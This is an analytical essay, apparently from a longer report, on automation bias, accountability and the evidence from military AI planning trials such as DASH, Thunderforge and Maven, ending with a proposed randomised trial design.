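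Premise 2 is also largely true of a human staff's recommendation, but a commander can ask a staff officer what worried them or what they nearly recommended. Software offers less opportunity for such questions, although a commander who approved the criteria and weights beforehand has made at least part of the decision. The answer to premise 2 is to let someone add an option and have the software compare it with the others on equal terms.

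The evidence for premise 3 is mixed. Cadets usually resisted wrong advice, and the Israeli personnel were reluctant to accept an algorithm's advice at all. But the cadets judged one aircraft at a time, and they had not first spent a week using software that was right every morning. The Army War College team's experience suggests that a complete plan may be harder to resist than a single label, because rejecting it means starting again.

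Premise 4 seems right. A commander who agrees with the software nine times out of ten may still be exercising judgement, if he or she would have refused a bad recommendation. Trainers can use this premise to test a staff by planting faults in the recommendations. If a staff with ten minutes catches two out of twenty serious faults, its approval is close to nominal at that speed. If it catches eighteen, the argument fails for that staff and task. The result should determine how fast a headquarters may work, because both staffs would satisfy a rule requiring only a human signature.

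Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the argument succeeds whatever the individual's habits. An officer who obeys such a procedure isn't showing automation bias, and the decision belongs largely to whoever wrote the procedure.

### Remedies in the interface and in training

*Forming one's own estimate first* is the remedy Wilcox and Metcalf emphasise. It gives the staff something to compare with the software's answer. In the Mars and aircraft experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helped. A period without AI didn't stop the War College team from anchoring either. A stricter version would have each officer write down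 a preferred plan and its main risk before opening the ranking. For the rescue, this might take five minutes, which seems acceptable.

Showing commanders the rejected options should help them notice what a single recommendation leaves out. Seeing how close the helicopter came to being recommended would discourage them from treating the choice as settled. None of these experiments tested this, and a list of weak alternatives could make the first option look better than it is. The display should therefore show the best rejected plan and what would have to change for it to be recommended instead.

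The case for *training with faulty advice* is stronger. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training to see the models' limitations for themselves. But too many faults could make staff rely on the advice too little, as people may do after seeing an algorithm err. Trainers should therefore mix good advice with bad and count errors of both over-reliance and under-reliance. They should also reveal the faults promptly, before the staff draws the wrong lesson from the outcome.

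Pfaff, drawing on work by John Zerilli and others, argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Each error is then more dangerous, but fewer may get through in total. For example, if one system gives ten bad recommendations in 100 and an alert staff catches half, five get through, whereas a better system that gives only one lets through just that one, even if a complacent staff misses it. The worry is that this remaining error will come when the enemy does something new, which is when an error may do the most harm. Pfaff therefore recommends judging how well the people and software together notice and adapt to changes, and repeating the assessment as conditions change.

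CSET recommends recording incidents in the way the services already keep mishap reports. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add "narrative audits", in which commanders write down their reasoning. The records should include good advice that a staff rejected and bad advice that it caught, because reports of accidents alone would teach people only to distrust the system. They should also preserve what the screen showed at the time. Otherwise investigators, like the players in the naval game, will have a bad result and no reliable way to tell which recommendation caused it.

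CSET recommends that a responsible-AI officer in each unit keep these records, teach colleagues about the systems and report problems to a higher authority. It also recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of units. These proposals are sensible by analogy with safety programmes, but CSET does not claim to have tried them. The officer would need protected access to someone outside the unit, since the hardest incident to report is one in which the commander ignored a warning. The post could also do harm if everyone else left checking the software to the officer.

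### Losing the skill of planning

All these remedies assume that the staff can recognise a bad plan. Pfaff warns that relying on AI can erode cognitive skills, which may be too hard to regain when people need them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry especially about what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Officers develop it by repeatedly making their own judgements, so a generation that mostly approves AI drafts might never acquire it.

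The mechanism is plausible, and officers' trouble reading CADET's timetables supports part of it. A staff that receives a finished plan may know what the boat should do at 16:20 but not why 16:40 would be too late. This is a loss of understanding, which may in turn lead to a loss of skill.

AI might also improve training. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise at the college in which student staff groups used AI to generate the enemy's reactions, then met to review and validate them. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the exercise sped up the work and encouraged deeper work on doctrine. Students may learn more by finding fault with twenty enemy moves than by inventing the three they would have time for on their own. But the reported benefits are the judgement of people promoting the change, and an exercise can't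 show the effects of five years of daily use.

Few commanders would mind if their staffs forgot how to format an order. Forgetting how to estimate the time a boat needs to reach the beach would matter more, because officers use that skill to catch the software's mistakes and would need it if the network failed. A headquarters could protect the skill by planning some operations by hand every month and having outsiders grade the results. If the grades fell from year to year, the Army would have a measurement of skill loss, which this debate lacks. For daily work, Wilcox and Metcalf propose a simpler rule that planners stop using the AI whenever they no longer understand the plan.

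### Who answers for a bad recommendation

Wilcox and Metcalf state the military position plainly: the commander remains responsible for execution, and the person who briefs a plan owns its consequences. Accepting a machine's recommendation doesn't transfer responsibility to the machine, which can't be punished or relieved of command. But the commander's responsibility doesn't make everyone else blameless. Suppose the boat runs out of fuel on the way back:

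| What went wrong | Who should answer, besides the commander |
|---|---|
| The display showed that the fuel figure was six hours old, and nobody rang the skipper | The staff officer who had to check it |
| The software presented the old figure as current | The developers, and the officials who tested and approved it |
| A standing order forbade delaying a launch to check the data | Whoever issued the order |
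| The skipper reported the wrong figure | The skipper |

Responsibility is harder to divide when the fault lies in a value judgement instead of a number. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that designers can build political and ethical choices into a system without commanders seeing them, which breaks the chain of accountability. If a default setting ranks speed above the rescuers' safety, a commander who accepts the first plan has endorsed a priority that somebody else chose. It is fair to hold the commander responsible for that priority only if the display shows it and lets the commander change it. Otherwise, most of the responsibility should stay with the people who chose the setting and those who approved the system for use.

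The way a force assigns blame will also affect how its officers use the advice. If a crew is lost, an officer who overruled the software has a record of ignoring a recommendation rated at 0.79, while an officer who followed it can cite the recommendation in their defense. If investigators treat the first officer more harshly, others will learn to accept the top-ranked option, and training in automation bias is unlikely to change that. Investigators should ask both officers what they knew, what they had time to check, and whether their reasons were sound when they gave the order.

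## Results from military trials and operations

Nobody knows how often the software is right in practice, which makes it harder to judge an officer who overrules a recommendation. Most of the public evidence from serving crews comes from the US Air Force, which has tested planning tools since 2025 in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the Air Force's press office or from interviews with people involved in the series, who have an interest in it looking successful.

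### The DASH trials

A DASH trial runs for two weeks in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Several companies and a team of military programmers each write a tool for one kind of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, use the tools in simulated battles and tell the programmers what to fix. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 such decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, so one trial covers only a small part of planning.

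| Trial | Task for the software | Software teams | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend what could be done about something on the map | 5 | US and Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon system for an identified target | 7 | US |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate whole courses of action | 7 | US, Canadian and British |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 7 | US Air Force and Space Force |
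| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | Not published | US Air Force and Space Force |

The first task covered more than targeting, since the right action might be a rescue or a resupply run. Crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews had, with errors "on par with human error".

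Because every crew worked unaided first, some of that gain could come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make a crew seven times faster, but it could easily hide a modest rise in errors. The organisers could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the tools.

### Six thousand options in an hour

Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools in DASH 2 responded in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Their accuracy was again about the same as people's.

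Published figures for how much faster the software is than people differ widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force member of the same team, said that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The software was therefore 120 times faster for the whole batch, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times faster per course of action. Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent reading and choosing, but the Air Force hasn't explained the difference.

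Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to get through one tool's output. In practice, the crews relied on the software's ranking, so the ranking determined which options they looked at.

Software that makes errors at the same rate as people but produces 30 times as many plans will also produce 30 times as many bad plans. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single correction to its algorithm would reportedly have raised that above 90 per cent.

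General Claude said that some of the plans would not have worked. He gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in which a weapon with an infrared sensor was chosen for a target under cloud. An error like that is harder to notice than an absurd one, and a tired battle manager with several taskings waiting might well approve it. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

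The crews did find a use for the long lists. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said that he lacked the training to fully use other services' equipment. A tool that suggests unfamiliar options is most valuable to people without that training, but they also have more trouble judging whether its suggestions are good.

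### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

In DASH 3, people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans met that standard, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

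The comparison is between the best of several systems and typical human performance. The Air Force has not published how the average system did, how many plans the judges assessed, who the judges were, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Luck also inflates the top system's score, as it does for the best of many simulated plans. If seven systems each had a true success rate of 85 per cent and each was tested on 30 plans, the top score would average about 93 per cent.

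The human figure of 48 per cent may be less reliable, because people who need 19 minutes per problem produce few plans in a one-hour session. If it came from 12 good plans out of 25, the true rate could be between about 30 and 67 per cent. Even so, a gap of 49 points is probably too wide to be due to chance.

Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Most crew members had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well each missile and jammer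 worked, but people forgot or misremembered their contents under stress.

The software received the same documents, but the company behind the best system first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the prose into a form its algorithm could use. The 97 per cent result therefore depended on the people who prepared the data as well as on the software. In a war the data would change constantly, and somebody would have to keep redoing that work.

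The trial is still decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can follow a large set of written constraints better than hurried people can. Real staffs are also overloaded and inexperienced, and software that stores the range of every missile has an advantage over a person who read about it the day before. The trial is much weaker evidence about how the tool would compare with an experienced staff doing familiar work.

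The trial also didn't properly test the weakness that General Claude had described after DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but recommending a weapon that can't see through cloud is a different kind of mistake. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

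### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH). One company's tool proposed actions, a second matched each action to a suitable weapon or other capability, and a third added whatever else the mission needed, such as tankers or jamming. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, this was the first of the trials in which Space Force members took part alongside airmen. A common interface and software for exchanging data let the organisers replace one company's tool with another's.

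When tools are joined together, their errors can compound, which the earlier trials could not show. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way, the final plan is right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 70 per cent each, the figure drops to 34 per cent. Having people check the output between steps would raise these figures but slow the process somewhat.

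Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that a week earlier his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. The team had also had another week of practice by then. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the first trends resembled earlier results, but that analysis was still under way. There are no published error rates for the combined tools.

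A Space Force member led the crew in the July 2026 trial. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the official U.S. Air Force account by Henley, lists the tasks as recommending actions against targets and quickly generating courses of action. It gives no figures for speed or viability, but it does describe better measurement. Government software recorded how each run went, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to crews and developers. The rules of engagement also changed during the scenario.

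Elizabeth Frost, who led the trial for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same basic mental challenges in every domain. One mixed crew in one two-week event is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Ohlund said the trial focused on game theory and on decisions with no perfect answer, which is more promising because the earlier published results lack an opponent that makes its own choices.

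### Thunderforge and the missing report

Thunderforge is a project for larger headquarters run by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. In March 2025, the unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract to build planning tools with software from Anduril and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive the tools first. These headquarters plan whole campaigns, so the tools deal with longer documents and slower decisions than those of a battle manager.

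Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page promoting an e-book, advertises a 36 per cent cut in strategic and operational planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about the e-book, reports the gain only for mission analysis, which planning teams finished 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The summary credits the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization". No report by that organisation appears to be public.

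The difference in wording matters because mission analysis is only one step of planning. If it takes 30 per cent of the total planning time, shortening it by 36 per cent saves about 11 per cent overall.

The claim is still plausible. Control groups would make this design better than DASH 1's before-and-after comparison, and the time saving is smaller than in the staff-college experiment, where AI agents cut the time from about five hours to two. Small Wars Journal reports that setting up the agents took half of those two hours, so a second analysis might have been quicker. But without the Thunderforge report, outsiders cannot check how many teams took part, who graded their work, or whether the graders knew which teams had used AI.

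Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), which urges NATO to adopt AI decision-support systems, calls them "already proven" in American pilot projects but leaves the operational evidence to later papers. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff faces a simulated enemy. The exercise may have offered a chance for a proper test, but the command doesn't appear to have published a comparison of how the staff did with and without the tools.

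### Maven's hundredfold saving

The Maven Smart System has moved well beyond trials. It combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship tracks and classified intelligence in one display, and uses image recognition to find and follow possible targets. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started nearly ten years ago.

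The well-known comparison of 20 people using Maven in 2022 with the 2,000 who did targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq is loose. Any targeting team in 2022 would have had faster networks, better digital maps and far more drone video than a team in 2003. The two groups also worked in different circumstances, so it is hard to say that they did the same job. The comparison also leaves out how often either group chose a wrong target.

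Maven may well have saved a lot of staff even after allowing for all this. If other changes had cut the necessary staff tenfold, Maven would still account for another tenfold cut. Testing this would require a second team of 20 to work on the same targets with the equipment of 2022 but without Maven.

NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version had reached full operational capability, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). About 550 people had used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. Full operational capability means that NATO considers the software complete and its users ready, but it does not show whether NATO's headquarters now make better decisions.

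### Operation Epic Fury

The US military used several AI tools at once in Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran that began in February 2026. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, seated its data scientists beside the operations staff instead of in another building. Ryan Samuelson, the command's AI chief, told Vincent that they had 24 hours to produce a first version of each tool and built about 33 applications on Maven in two weeks.

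One application read incoming diplomatic cables and picked out those that might affect transport, such as new restrictions on flying over a country. Another summarised the past day's movements and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that had previously taken four or five people several hours. Some of the applications are still in use, which suggests that the staff found them helpful. It would be more useful to know how often a summary left out a cable that closed an air route than how much time was saved, because language models often omit things when they analyse a mission.

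Lieutenant General Michael Conley, commander of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May that AI tools were converting top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to a lower classification and sending it to aircraft within two or three seconds. People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to do this. Conley said the command had data indicating that the faster process had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

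Faster warnings could plausibly save aircraft. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers between 65 and 100 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning delayed that long could easily come too late. Counting the aircraft saved is harder, because it requires estimating how many would have been shot down without the warning. Crews might have turned away for other reasons, or the missile battery might have missed. The command has not published its data. Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft by the time of Seck's report, but that number is little help in estimating how many would otherwise have been lost.

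All these applications summarise information or move it to the people who need it, and none ranks courses of action. The public record of the war therefore supports using AI for these functions better than it supports using AI to recommend decisions. There have been disappointments in these functions too, and *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some early results in the services have fallen short of the hype.

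### The school in Minab

A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab during the operation drew attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. Maven can identify possible targets, but it has not been established that it proposed this one or that AI had any causal role in the strike.

Critics and defenders of AI targeting can easily talk past each other here, because software might have contributed in several ways, or not at all:

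- It might have mistaken the school for a military building.
- It might have passed on an old record, made by people, of what the building was used for.
- It might have had nothing to do with choosing the target, but have sped up the campaign so much that the people checking targets had too little time.
- People might have made the error with no help from software.

Each case would need a different remedy. Better image recognition would help in the first but not the second, where somebody needs to check the age of the record. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need more than a commander's signature on the order. They would need to know who or what first proposed the target, how old the information was, what the reviewers' screens showed and how long the reviewers had to look.

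At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses gave a more general warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, because AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). DASH 2, with its 300 options per problem, gives this warning some support, regardless of what happened in Minab.

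### What speed and viability leave out

All three plans for the stranded crew are viable, but using only the boat is the least likely to succeed. A system that always proposed that plan could still score 100 per cent for viability.

The gain in speed also shrinks, as it does for Thunderforge, because generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. If the whole process takes four hours, cutting this step from 19 minutes to one saves 18 minutes, or 7.5 per cent of the total. In the rescue, it may save no time if the staff has its ranking at 15:31 but can't reach the boat's skipper until 16:00.

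Most important, the published results from these trials don't show whether crews with the software win more often against an enemy who reacts. Speed ought to help, because a plan made quickly is based on fresher information and leaves the enemy less time to move. But it could also lead a commander to commit forces before an important report arrives. And an enemy who has seen a few of the software's plans may learn to expect the next one. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks is an empirical question, and a trial could answer it:

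1. Assign crews at random to three groups. One uses its existing tools, another gets the AI as well, and the remaining crews get a simple rule, such as serving the most important task first.
2. Have experienced officers play the enemy. They should be free to change their plans, have a reason to want to win, and not know which kind of crew they face.
3. Define success beforehand by the commander's intent, and report losses, civilian harm and damage to other missions separately. For the rescue, success would mean recovering the crew and keeping the patient alive.
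4. Let ordinary staff prepare the data and keep the companies' engineers out of the room. Plant some outdated reports, and jam communications in some of the missions.
5. Keep the software unchanged throughout. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND study based on interviews with 16 people who run randomised trials of AI assistance, list versioned test systems and standard libraries of tasks among the solutions now emerging.
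6. Count every crew in the group it started in, even if it stops using the AI. In an earlier DARPA test, The War Zone reports, a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him. A tool that crews switch off has not helped them, however good its advice.
7. Publish the results of every system, including the bad ones, and have judges assess the written plans without knowing who made them, as the evaluators of CADET did.

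The trial would have to be large. If unaided crews win half their missions, detecting a rise to 65 per cent would take about 170 missions per group, or 510 across three groups, by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect). It would take more if each crew fought several missions, because a good crew tends to keep winning. At ten missions a day, a two-week event would yield about 100, so the Air Force would need at least five events, and it expected to hold only four wargames in 2026. The trial would be expensive, but it would cost much less than equipping every headquarters with software that might not help.

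Somebody independent of the developers should run the simulator trial. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the Pentagon should modernise its testing and invest in testing sites, and warns that deep cuts to its testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI. The simulator would also need checking, since its rules determine who wins. Repeating some of the missions in field exercises, with real vehicles and radios, would show whether the advantage holds outside the simulator.

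After the first round, the officers playing the enemy should get a week to study the software's recommendations before the second. If the aided crews win more often in the first round but lose that lead in the second, the software has become predictable. If they plan faster in both rounds but win no more often, the delay that matters is probably elsewhere, perhaps in getting permission or moving the aircraft, and a faster planner won't remove it.
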